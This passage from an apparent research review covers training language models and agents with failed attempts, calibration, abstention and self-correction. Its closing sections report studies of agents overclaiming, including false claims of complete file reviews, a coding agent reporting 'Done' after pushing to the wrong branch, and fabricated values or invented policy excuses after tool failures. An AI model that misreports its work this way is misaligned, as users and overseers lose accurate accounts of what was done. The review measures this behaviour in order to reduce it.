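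The contribution of the recovery data in fine-tuning is less clear. The main experiments don't include a student trained on an equal number of DeepSeek's runs from a clean start, and the other studies show that almost any runs from a strong teacher help. The final model also improved from 73.3% to 93.3% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems that involve no terminal and no failed attempt. Some of the gain on terminal tasks may therefore come from general improvement.

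Xie, Feng and colleagues also measured how often agents recovered from five types of error, such as choosing a wrong strategy or using a command incorrectly. A model judged whether the agent had recovered, and people checked its judgments. Recovery practice led to higher recovery rates than ordinary reinforcement learning for all five types. But the trained model still recovered from at most 32% of its errors of each type, except incorrect use of commands.

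### When failed attempts do harm

*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that labeling failed attempts didn't make them useful for training robots. Its tasks contain hidden traps that defeat the obvious approach, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns counterclockwise. The study fine-tuned two robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. One version of each policy trained only on successful attempts. The other trained on both successes and failures, each labeled with its outcome in the instruction, and was asked for a success at test time.

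Given up to three attempts at each of 31 new setups, the first policy solved seven after training on successes alone and two after training on both successes and failures. The second policy's total fell from six to one. The numbers are small, but both policies also got worse on the setups they had trained on. Because the amount of training was fixed, adding failures meant less training on successes, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of the failures themselves. The label also gave no reason for a failure, so a policy trained on a robot turning a key the wrong way would have little information about why the lock stayed closed.

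Wrong labels can be much worse than uninformative ones. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), copies of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped in a simulated online store by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted, which Kongsilp calls lessons. The judge went by the true outcome, the model's own opinion or the simulated shopper's reaction, depending on the copy. Some lessons were failures that the judge had mistaken for successes, often because a shopper had politely thanked the model after it bought nothing.

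Across 97 copies, the share of failures among the lessons in the first two weeks predicted the score on day 14. The Spearman correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a higher share of failures always went with a lower score. The correlation weakened to −0.61 without the copies that learned from the true outcome, which had no failed lessons. Kongsilp notes that it is also partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from.

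The first night gives stronger evidence because all the copies started at about the same level. Of 20 copies that learned from a separate model's reading of the shopper's reactions, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3 out of 100. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and it had never trained on anything. These copies had at most six lessons on the first night, so one failure could make up most of their training.

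This result suggests that training on failures mistaken for successes can do harm, though the model was very small and had very little data. It doesn't show that correctly labeled failures do harm. Clean lessons also didn't guarantee lasting improvement. Four copies with an improved judge had few failures among their lessons, but they learned only about two lessons a day and had lost most of their gains by day 60.

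The collapsed copies also show that measuring persistence by effort can be misleading. They bought something in only 4% of test tasks, compared with 19% before any training. Because an attempt ended only with a purchase or after 15 steps, they nearly always used all 15 steps and would look extremely persistent if judged by the number of steps they took.

### Measuring useful persistence

Retry counts, such as those Ye and colleagues reported for models trained on artificial mistakes, have the same weakness. Even a higher success rate after several attempts may come from luck, because a model that learns nothing from its failures will sometimes succeed on the next try.

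To separate learning from luck, LEAF runs two kinds of retries after the same failed attempt, one by the agent with its full history and one by a fresh agent with no memory of the failure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, controlling the robot through commands, solved 45% of the setups on its first attempt. Within three attempts, it solved 62% without memory and 86% with it. Retrying alone therefore added 17 percentage points, and memory of earlier attempts added another 24.

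Li and Li found the opposite for formal proofs, where models often did worse when they could see their own failed proof. One likely reason is that a failed movement reveals something new about the world, such as a lid that didn't show in the camera image. A failed proof adds little that the model couldn't have worked out from the theorem.

The contents of the history also matter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed its first attempt on 57 setups that the researchers could reset. Given two more attempts, it solved 14 with no memory, 22 with the earlier images, 29 with the robot's status reports as well, and 36 with its full history, including its own commands and reasoning. The agents did not train on these histories, but the result suggests that a process record should include what the agent observed as well as what it did.

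Agents can also vary their attempts without trying anything new. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 knew only that an attempt had failed and didn't identify the hidden cause, they blamed an imprecise movement in 51% of cases and adjusted the speed, force or distance. A measure that counts only exact repetition would miss these adjustments. When the researchers revealed the cause, but not how to fix it, Claude's success rate rose from 43% to 93%. These agents kept trying, but often didn't understand why they had failed.

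### Making a model continue after a failure

Other models stop too soon. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that look for small details in large images, such as the text on a distant sign. These models can zoom in on parts of the image before they answer. One model gave up or answered too early in 75% of its failures, and another did so in 85%.

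Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the first model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 42.5% to 50.0% on the hardest problems, but nearly all the improvement came early in training. On many problems, every attempt failed, so the model had no success to learn from. The researchers' method, Persistent Exploration, changes what happens after a wrong answer in training:

1. The program deletes the answer and the reasoning just before it, but keeps everything the model has already looked at.
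2. It adds a short text saying that the evidence is not yet decisive and another region needs checking.
3. It forces the model to zoom in again before it can answer.
4. It repeats this until the answer is right or the budget runs out.

Between 18% and 29% of the attempts that first failed eventually succeeded. Training the model on these longer attempts then made the early wrong answers less probable. The model also learned to judge whether to accept an answer or keep looking, which it has to do at test time because nobody can tell it that it is wrong.

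Accuracy on the hardest problems rose to 66.0%. The ordinarily trained model reached only 52.8% when forced to use all its turns at test time, so the model had to learn how to use the extra turns. Training with more fresh attempts at unsolved problems raised accuracy to 59.4%, which suggests that continuing from a failed search is better than starting over. The method still reached 65.1% without the penalty on early wrong answers, so most of its advantage on these problems came from continuing failed searches.

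A good measure of persistence is how much a model improves when given more turns. Across all difficulty levels, the ordinarily trained model solved 63.3% of problems with two turns and 62.7% with ten, so the extra turns did not help. The model trained with Persistent Exploration improved from 65.2% to 70.3%. It also stopped early less often, by 14 percentage points, and recovered by changing its strategy more often, by 44 points, according to a separate model that read the search logs.

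During training, however, the program had the right answer and made the model continue only when the model's answer was wrong. A model also needs to recognize when further work is pointless, and Sarch and colleagues name more selective persistence as a next step.

### Persistence in comparisons of training data

Persistent Exploration changes how a model practices rather than which records it is trained on, so it doesn't show whether training on failed runs makes a model persistent. Ouyang and colleagues' experiment comes closer, because it compares equal numbers of runs with and without errors and measures behavior as well as accuracy. But the share of turns that lead to errors doesn't measure recovery, because it falls whether a model repeats failed steps less often, makes fewer mistakes to begin with, or gives up after the first one.

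In later results from Ouyang and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning cut the smaller model's error turns from 31.6% to 10.3%, a much larger change than masking had made, and shortened its runs from 17.4 turns to 11.7. The researchers suspect that the model avoided some errors by exploring less. Their full method, which also rewarded partial progress, used slightly more turns, made fewer errors and solved more tasks.

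Zhu and colleagues did count loops and runs that ended without a change to the code, but their pull requests contained no rejected work.

Researchers could train three copies of one model on the same agent runs, one with the errors intact, one with the errors masked and one with the failed branches cut out, using the same number of tokens for each. They could then start every copy from the same failures saved in ReTerm's snapshots and compare useful retries, loops and early stopping. Some of the saved tasks should be impossible, so that a copy that never stops doesn't get the best score.

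## Calibration and exploratory reasoning

To decide sensibly whether to stop or continue, an agent must be able to estimate how likely its current answer is to be right. Reasoning models are useful for studying these estimates because they write out false starts, checks and revisions before they answer. This text resembles a process record, but the model produces it itself while working on the question.

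### Stated confidence in reasoning models

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and rated its confidence in each answer on a ten-level scale, from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90 to 100%). In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

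Two of the sets ask for facts, and long reasoning does little for accuracy on such questions. The results on these sets therefore help to rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that the reasoning models looked better calibrated only because they got more answers right. On TriviaQA, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct answered 71.8% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.129. R1-Distill-Qwen, a related model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, answered 72.7% correctly and had an ECE of 0.042. On the other factual set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven percentage points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart but still had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246).

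The ordinary Qwen model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence levels. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, but it rarely chose a level below 50 to 60%. On the harder set of facts, where it got about half the answers right, its ECE was 0.195. Reasoning models were therefore better calibrated than ordinary ones, but they were not well calibrated on every kind of question.

In the three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. When an ordinary model's answer was not among the options, its absence revealed the mistake, and the model picked the closest option and lowered its confidence from 95% to 85%.

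### Removing the detours from the reasoning

To see when the improvement arises, Yoon and colleagues stopped the models after each tenth of their reasoning and had them answer immediately. On the factual questions, the reasoning models generally became better calibrated as they reasoned further. The ordinary models did not, and some got worse. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen settles early on the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes and never changes its answer, but its confidence rises when it recalls another of his reforms, falls when it considers Pericles, and rises again when it rules Pericles out.

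The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to edit R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, removing the hedges in one version and the detours in another. They had R1-Distill-Qwen state its answer and confidence from the edited text. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

| Reasoning in view | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the discussion of its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
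| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without detours and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the detours from the reasoning nearly quadrupled the expected calibration error (ECE) without reducing accuracy. The edited reasoning contained only the steps that supported the final answer. A model given only those steps has no record of which alternatives it considered or how easily it ruled them out.

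Without the hedges, the model became overconfident but got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It nearly always stated either 95% or 65% confidence, and most of its mistakes were at 65%. Hedges therefore seem to affect mainly how high the stated confidence is, while detours also help the model tell which answers are right. The two effects are not fully separate, because cutting a detour also removes the hedges inside it and shortens the text. Cutting the same amount of other text would have been a useful control.

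### The text in view and the training corpus

Ordinary models also became better calibrated when Yoon and colleagues put three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning in the prompt. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and Qwen2.5-Instruct's fell from 0.135 to 0.091. Qwen3, which can answer with or without extended reasoning, was also better calibrated with it. Both tests changed only the text the model wrote before answering, not its weights.

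The method is less dependable with smaller models. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tried similar prompting on six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using competition mathematics. They measured confidence differently, as the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The prompting lowered ECE for four of the models, but raised it from 0.376 to 0.605 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.093 to 0.275 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A model may need to be fairly capable before detours in its reasoning help it judge whether its answer is correct.

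These experiments are good evidence that exploratory text helps a capable model while that text is in its context. They do not show that training on other people's dead ends would have the same effect, since nobody changed a training corpus and measured the result. Training still matters indirectly, because it determines whether a model explores without prompting.

Comparing R1-Distill-Qwen with Qwen2.5-Instruct doesn't isolate the effect of training on reasoning full of detours. R1-Distill-Qwen learned from such reasoning, but the two models also differ in their training questions, the source of the answers and the rest of their later training. R1 also generated the detours itself, having learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, so the comparison provides little evidence about training on human notebooks or revision histories.

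### Overconfidence from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually marks answers right or wrong, as most tests do, so it also rewards guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) found that this kind of training worsens calibration, and *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen et al., 2026) reports that it leaves models far too confident in their wrong answers.

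This is compatible with the better calibration of reasoning models, because the two studies made different comparisons. Damani and colleagues examined how reinforcement learning changes a model. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models, which may have become overconfident through their own training on human preferences. Also, R1-Distill-Qwen learned by imitation, so its calibration is not evidence of how reinforcement learning would have affected it. Reinforcement learning can harm calibration even while it encourages exploratory text that improves calibration.

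In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same data for both. The data covered seven tasks and included practice in judging its own answers. They state in their summary that reinforcement learning made the model's confidence less reliable, but their results are weaker evidence of this than the summary suggests. Reinforcement learning lowered average expected calibration error from 0.163 to 0.135, which they attribute to higher accuracy, and left AUROC almost unchanged.

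The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the damage to its calibration could have happened earlier. Fine-tuning lowered ECE to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Xie, Liu and Yao attribute this to fine-tuning matching the frequencies in the training data, while reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model toward the best-scoring answer even if its advantage is small. But matching frequencies only calibrates a model to its corpus, and it helps here because the training data included judgments of the model's own answers.

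### Backtracking without an error

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, had Gemini 2.0 Pro classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's solutions to logic and mathematics problems. The large majority of it served no purpose. If detours improve calibration, one might instead expect a model to backtrack mostly when it has made a mistake. Zhao and colleagues suggest that learning exactly when to go back is hard, so the model learned to do it often.

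The researchers also had Gemini act as a human rater and choose between two correct answers to the same question, one with backtracking and one without. It usually chose the one without. If human raters choose the same way, training on their choices could remove backtracking from a model's reasoning and, judging by Yoon and colleagues' ablation, make the model more overconfident.

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model when it backtracks. They sampled about 3,000 runs from each of three 32-billion-parameter models. In 84 to 89% of the runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it about five to nine times on average before stopping.

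The researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 at each proposed answer. They subtracted the model's average internal state at low ratings from its average at high ratings to get a "confidence direction". Adding this direction to the internal state made words such as "wait" and "but" less likely to come next, and subtracting it made them more likely. When the researchers kept adding the direction after an answer in the middle of a run, the model wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens on average and proposed about four fewer answers, with little loss of accuracy.

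The reverse did not hold, since a direction based on the difference between stopping and continuing changed how often the model backtracked but had little effect on its stated confidence. A model may therefore backtrack because its internal confidence is low, even when it has not found an error.

Adding confidence from the start shortened the runs by 8 to 20%, but it lowered one model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy. Some early doubt was evidently useful, unlike most of the later repetition.

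Cheng and colleagues caution that controlling backtracking in this way doesn't prove that a model normally uses the same signal. Stated confidence was only weakly related to whether the model stopped, and models sometimes stopped because they had spent a long time on the problem. In the two models trained with reinforcement learning, the internal measure of confidence was related to stopping. In the third, a model distilled from R1's reasoning, it was related to the probability of a backtracking word but not to stopping.

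Three models are too few to explain that difference, but one possibility is that a model can learn to imitate reconsideration from someone else's text without learning to stop when its own confidence is high. The same could happen with human process records, in which people backtrack for reasons the model has no access to.

A check that finds no mistake can still justify more confidence if it could have found one. Longer reasoning alone is not enough. When Yoon and colleagues added the word "Wait" to force models to keep reasoning, calibration did not reliably improve.

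### Questions without an answer

Models that give sensible confidence estimates on request may still not express doubt unprompted. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. In one, the user asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. A good response asks for the weight or explains what is missing.

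The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects reasoning training is mainly meant for. They often invented the missing information and answered confidently. Giving them more room to reason raised accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

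The models' reasoning expressed more doubt than their final answers did. One might expect this from a format that puts the search first and the polished solution last. It also explains how this result and Yoon and colleagues' can both be right. Yoon and colleagues' questions had answers, and their prompt asked for a confidence level, so their models had a place to express uncertainty.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning and preference training mostly improved abstention. The main exception was questions that lacked context. The final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, reduced abstention. This is stronger evidence about the cause than a comparison of unrelated models, but it comes from one training recipe, and the model that judged all the responses disagreed with human labels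 12% of the time.

Later work found the same problem in other models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests seven reasoning models on answerable and unanswerable questions. The models were worse at abstaining than at answering, and the gap was larger than in their non-reasoning versions. They also reasoned at least as long about the unanswerable questions as about the answerable ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) presents evidence that when a problem is unsolvable, reasoning models represent this internally but do not state it in their answers.

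A different reward can largely correct this behavior. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $c$ for "I don't know", with $c$ between 0 and 1. To get the most points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above $c$. In practice, ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward often produced a model that always abstained, because it then had almost no right answers left to learn from. The researchers instead maximized

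$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of a right answer and $p_E$ that of a wrong one. The first term falls without limit as right answers disappear, which keeps the model trying.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several values of $c$, each paired with an instruction about how careful to be. On competition mathematics, its error rate was 79.1% with the boldest instruction and 8.9% with the most cautious one, while the share of problems it solved differed by only 3.1 percentage points. Although it had trained only on mathematics, the cautious setting also scored 0.677 on AbstentionBench, compared with 0.590 for a regular Qwen3 instruction model of the same size. (The score, called F1, penalizes both missed and unnecessary abstentions.)

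A model can become more cautious without losing useful persistence. In the game Minesweeper, rewarding safe but incomplete games raised the share of wins from 67.4% to 77.4% and lowered the share of games that ended on a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. Without this reward, the model hit more mines late in the game, when a safe move that did not lead to a win earned it nothing. The training did not require a corpus of failed attempts, although the model did learn from its own failures.

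### Rewards for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues add a Brier penalty to the usual reward. If the model states confidence $c$, it earns $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. When its chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

$$q\bigl(1-(1-c)^2\bigr)-(1-q)c^2 = 2qc-c^2,$$

which is highest at $c=q$. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average by saying 60%, but only 0.27 by saying 90%. The best achievable reward is $q^2$, so the model also gains from being right more often.

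In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward, in a different form, on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors made with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. This change in calibration is far larger than any produced by the experiments with detours, and it came from rewarding the desired outcome directly.

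They also trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. Wrong answers without the marker lost the most points, and right answers without it earned the most. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, though part of that gain may come from formatting, because the original model often left out the final answer line.

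Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that a model tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, Qwen3-8B had a lower expected calibration error, but its confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The scores had mostly shifted among a few high values.

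Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a confidence target

$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}z,$$

where $q$ is the share of the 50 attempts that were right and $z$ is 1 if this attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 20 of the 50 were right, $q$ is 0.4, so the target is 0.7 for a right attempt and 0.2 for a wrong one. The average target is still 0.4, which is the model's true success rate on that question.

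CalibSFT keeps the model's own wrong attempts in the training data but masks the loss on their reasoning and answers, so the model learns only to write a low confidence after them. On correct attempts, it learns the reasoning as well as the confidence. This combines loss masking with a label placed after the attempt.

Wang, Luo and colleagues also balance the data so that every confidence target appears equally often, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1. Balancing changes the success rate in the data, as invented failures do in chemistry, but the researchers report that calibration stayed about as good. Starting from CalibSFT improved the calibration of five reinforcement-learning methods across 16 benchmarks, while accuracy stayed similar.

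### Failed attempts against successes only

Yeom and colleagues' method, EpiCaR, comes closest to comparing training on records that include failures with training on finished work. It builds on STaR, in which a model attempts problems and then trains only on its successful solutions. EpiCaR also trains the model to imitate successful solutions, but it uses wrong solutions only for a second task, in which the model sees both right and wrong solutions of its own and learns to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether each is correct.

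The table shows the results on competition mathematics after three rounds of training.

| Model | ECE, successes only | ECE, EpiCaR | AUROC, successes only | AUROC, EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
| Llama, 3B | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama, 8B | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Qwen, 1.7B | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
| Qwen, 4B | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
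| Qwen, 8B | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

EpiCaR improved AUROC for all six models, but ECE got worse for the two smallest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems the models had not trained on, AUROC rose for all six while ECE got worse for four. For the largest Qwen model, ECE rose from 0.215 to 0.364. Learning from failures therefore improved the models' ranking of their answers more consistently than it improved the accuracy of their stated probabilities. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest training the probabilities directly.

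They also argue that training only on successes makes models overconfident, but their figures only partly support this. Compared with the untrained models, success-only training barely changed ECE for the three Llama models, raised it for two of the Qwen models and lowered it slightly for the third.

Another weakness of the comparison is that EpiCaR's models practiced the same yes-or-no question that measured their confidence, while the success-only models did not. Some of the improvement may come from that practice rather than from a better understanding of failure. Having the success-only models practice the question on successes alone would not be a fair control, because the right answer would always be "yes". A better control would use another model's labeled solutions, which would test whether a model's own failures are especially useful.

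EpiCaR's failures are also complete wrong solutions with a label, whereas a process record shows a mistake, its discovery and what came next. Neither these studies nor the experiments with search traces, proofs, edit histories and agent runs compared the calibration of a model trained on process records with that of a model trained on the same records without the dead ends.

An and colleagues already have suitable data, since they trained models on proof searches with and without the failed branches, and Lean can check every result. Both models could estimate the chance of completing a proof, first from the same partial proof and then after exploring on their own. A difference in the first test would mean that training on dead ends had changed how the model judges evidence. If a difference appeared only in the second, the training would have taught the model to explore in a way that produces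 better evidence.

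## Self-correction and honest reports of failure

A model that detects a possible error in its answer can correct it, report it to the user, or both. It may replace a wrong number without mentioning the mistake, or report a failure that it can't repair. Researchers have studied the two abilities separately, and they have much better evidence on how training data affect correction than on how they affect reporting.

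### The same mistake in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 open non-reasoning models on the same errors in two positions. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1" and "3", and the model replies to it. In the other, the wrong answer is in the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the user's 3 can produce the right sum, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it leaves the same error uncorrected in its own reply.

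The test contains 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems with planted errors and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. If $a_{\text{own}}$ is the share of correct final answers when the error is in the model's reply, and $a_{\text{user}}$ the share when it is in the user's message, the self-correction blind spot is

$$1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}.$$

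With the average blind spot of 64.5%, a model that corrected 80% of the user's errors would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own reply.

This figure doesn't measure how often models overlook mistakes in ordinary use, because someone else had put the errors into their replies. Tsui also collected mistakes that several models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They clearly had the knowledge to fix the mistakes they corrected, but may have lacked the knowledge to fix the rest.

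### How far training data explain the blind spot

Tsui blames the data that developers use for fine-tuning. In five ordinary collections, the typical example contained no words such as "wait", "but" or "hold on", and the example at the 95th percentile contained one. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. Counting these words is a crude measure of self-correction, since "but" often introduces something else and the reasoning examples are much longer.

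The follow-up experiment is stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, using LoRA, a lightweight training method. The average blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The table shows the share of correct final answers before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | Error in own reply, before | Error in own reply, after | Error in user's message, before | Error in user's message, after |
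|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% |
| School mathematics | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Harder problems | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% |

Most of the improvement is real, because the model corrected far more errors in its own replies. But on two of the three tests it also became worse at correcting the user's errors, which makes the blind spot look smaller without any gain in self-correction. More than 98% of the examples came from subjects other than mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit. After a control run on a version of the same data, Tsui attributes a large share of the effect to the corrections. But the control data still contained solutions that ruled out wrong multiple-choice options, which is close to trying something and rejecting it.

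Tsui also found that adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models therefore already had much of the ability to correct these errors and only needed a trigger to use it. Fine-tuning data without corrections can explain why a model rarely writes "Wait" on its own, but not where the ability came from. Tsui suspects that models learn during pretraining that writers usually reconsider what they have written after such words. If so, ordinary web text contains enough corrections to teach the skill, even though most of it is finished work.

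This may also explain why LoRA worked here and failed for Ye and colleagues. Their model's internal state often registered a mistake, but its training data contained only error-free solutions to artificial problems, with no examples of corrections. Llama was trained on a great deal of ordinary text, so light fine-tuning may only have had to strengthen an existing tendency to correct mistakes.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models show that training on corrections does not always teach a model to correct itself. With extended reasoning on, the 32-billion-parameter model reached the right answer after 89.4% of the errors in its own reply. With reasoning off, it did so after 4.5%, or 79.3% if Tsui added "Wait". The model had learned to correct itself in only one of the two formats. A model trained on laboratory notebooks could likewise learn to retract mistakes in notebooks but not in reports.

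### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, explain the blind spot by how errors grow inside the model. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and represent its effect on later states with a matrix. The spectral radius of that matrix, $\rho$, indicates whether the disturbance grows or fades in the long run. According to their theory, the blind spot exists exactly when $\rho \ge 1$, and a word such as "Wait" overcomes it when

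$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho},$$

where $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the word changes the internal state.

These two claims are inconsistent. If $\rho$ is 1.5, the threshold is −0.2, so any word would remove the blind spot, including one with no effect on the model. The threshold is positive only when $\rho$ is below 1, and under the theory there is then no blind spot to remove. The proof also first derives the opposite inequality, with $\kappa$ below the threshold, and then reverses it without a convincing reason. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions came close to measured blind spots, but a good fit would not make the argument valid.

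They also argue that fine-tuning cannot teach self-correction and that reinforcement learning is necessary. Their proof covers only fine-tuning on demonstrations without errors, whereas Tsui's examples contained many corrections. The proof therefore gives no good reason to doubt that fine-tuning data affect how often a model corrects itself.

### Agents that overstate their work

Tsui's main measure counts only final answers, so a model that corrects an error without mentioning it still gets full credit. Other researchers have measured honesty more directly, by comparing an agent's final report with the log of what it did.

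In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files, such as a company's billing software or a collection of proofs, and to describe what their review covered. All the files fit within each model's context. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

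By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Their reports were misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. In about half of them, the agent claimed that the review was complete, and in a further quarter it didn't mention the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Smyth and colleagues made the reviews long enough to provoke incomplete work, so agents probably skip files less often on everyday tasks. Their figures for misleading reports are more worrying, because the agents were under no pressure to hide anything and their own logs recorded which files they had opened. Agents that falsely claimed to have read every file missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Making agents delegate work to other agents improved coverage but did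 not make their reports more honest.

False reports are common in real work too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from recorded conversations between software developers and coding agents. In 37.24% of them, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. The paper also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated what the work had achieved.

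Many of the false claims accompanied real work. In one conversation, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the pull request the user wanted to update had not changed. Automatic tests can't detect this kind of false claim, because the tests did pass.

Agents also sometimes understate their progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents handle simulated customer-service requests and end each message with a tag for the stage of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged the stage correctly at least 87% of the time before they acted and after they finished, but at most 11.5% of the time in between. For these and three other models, most of the wrong tags in the middle named a stage the agent had already passed. Three newer models did much better in the middle but correctly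 tagged completed tasks only 48% to 64% of the time.

A model that learned to be modest about everything would therefore make some of these errors worse. Process records might help because they include accounts of unfinished work, but Wang, Wang and Wu did not test this.

### When a tool returns nothing useful

An agent can also misreport a failure that it didn't cause. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash look up exact values, such as a bank balance, with a tool that always returned something unusable. The honest response was to say that the lookup had failed. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if the model gave a value without a warning, or gave a false reason for withholding one, such as that company policy didn't allow it.

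With a prompt like those in deployed products, 14.10% of responses to the 688 suitable requests were dishonest. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported the failure. It was 0.0% when the tool returned an error status and 45.3% when the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out.

The researchers then added a short instruction to the prompt that told the model to begin by stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" and listed the cases that count as failures. This reduced dishonest responses to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, reduced them only to 6.54%. The instruction also helped when added to the prompts of three widely used agent frameworks. Sethi and colleagues looked at nine such frameworks and found that none told the model what to do when a tool fails.

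Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed six models 100 plainly visible failures, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program, and people labeled 3,600 responses. With an ordinary prompt, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of cases, whereas Sethi and colleagues had found no dishonesty after an announced error.

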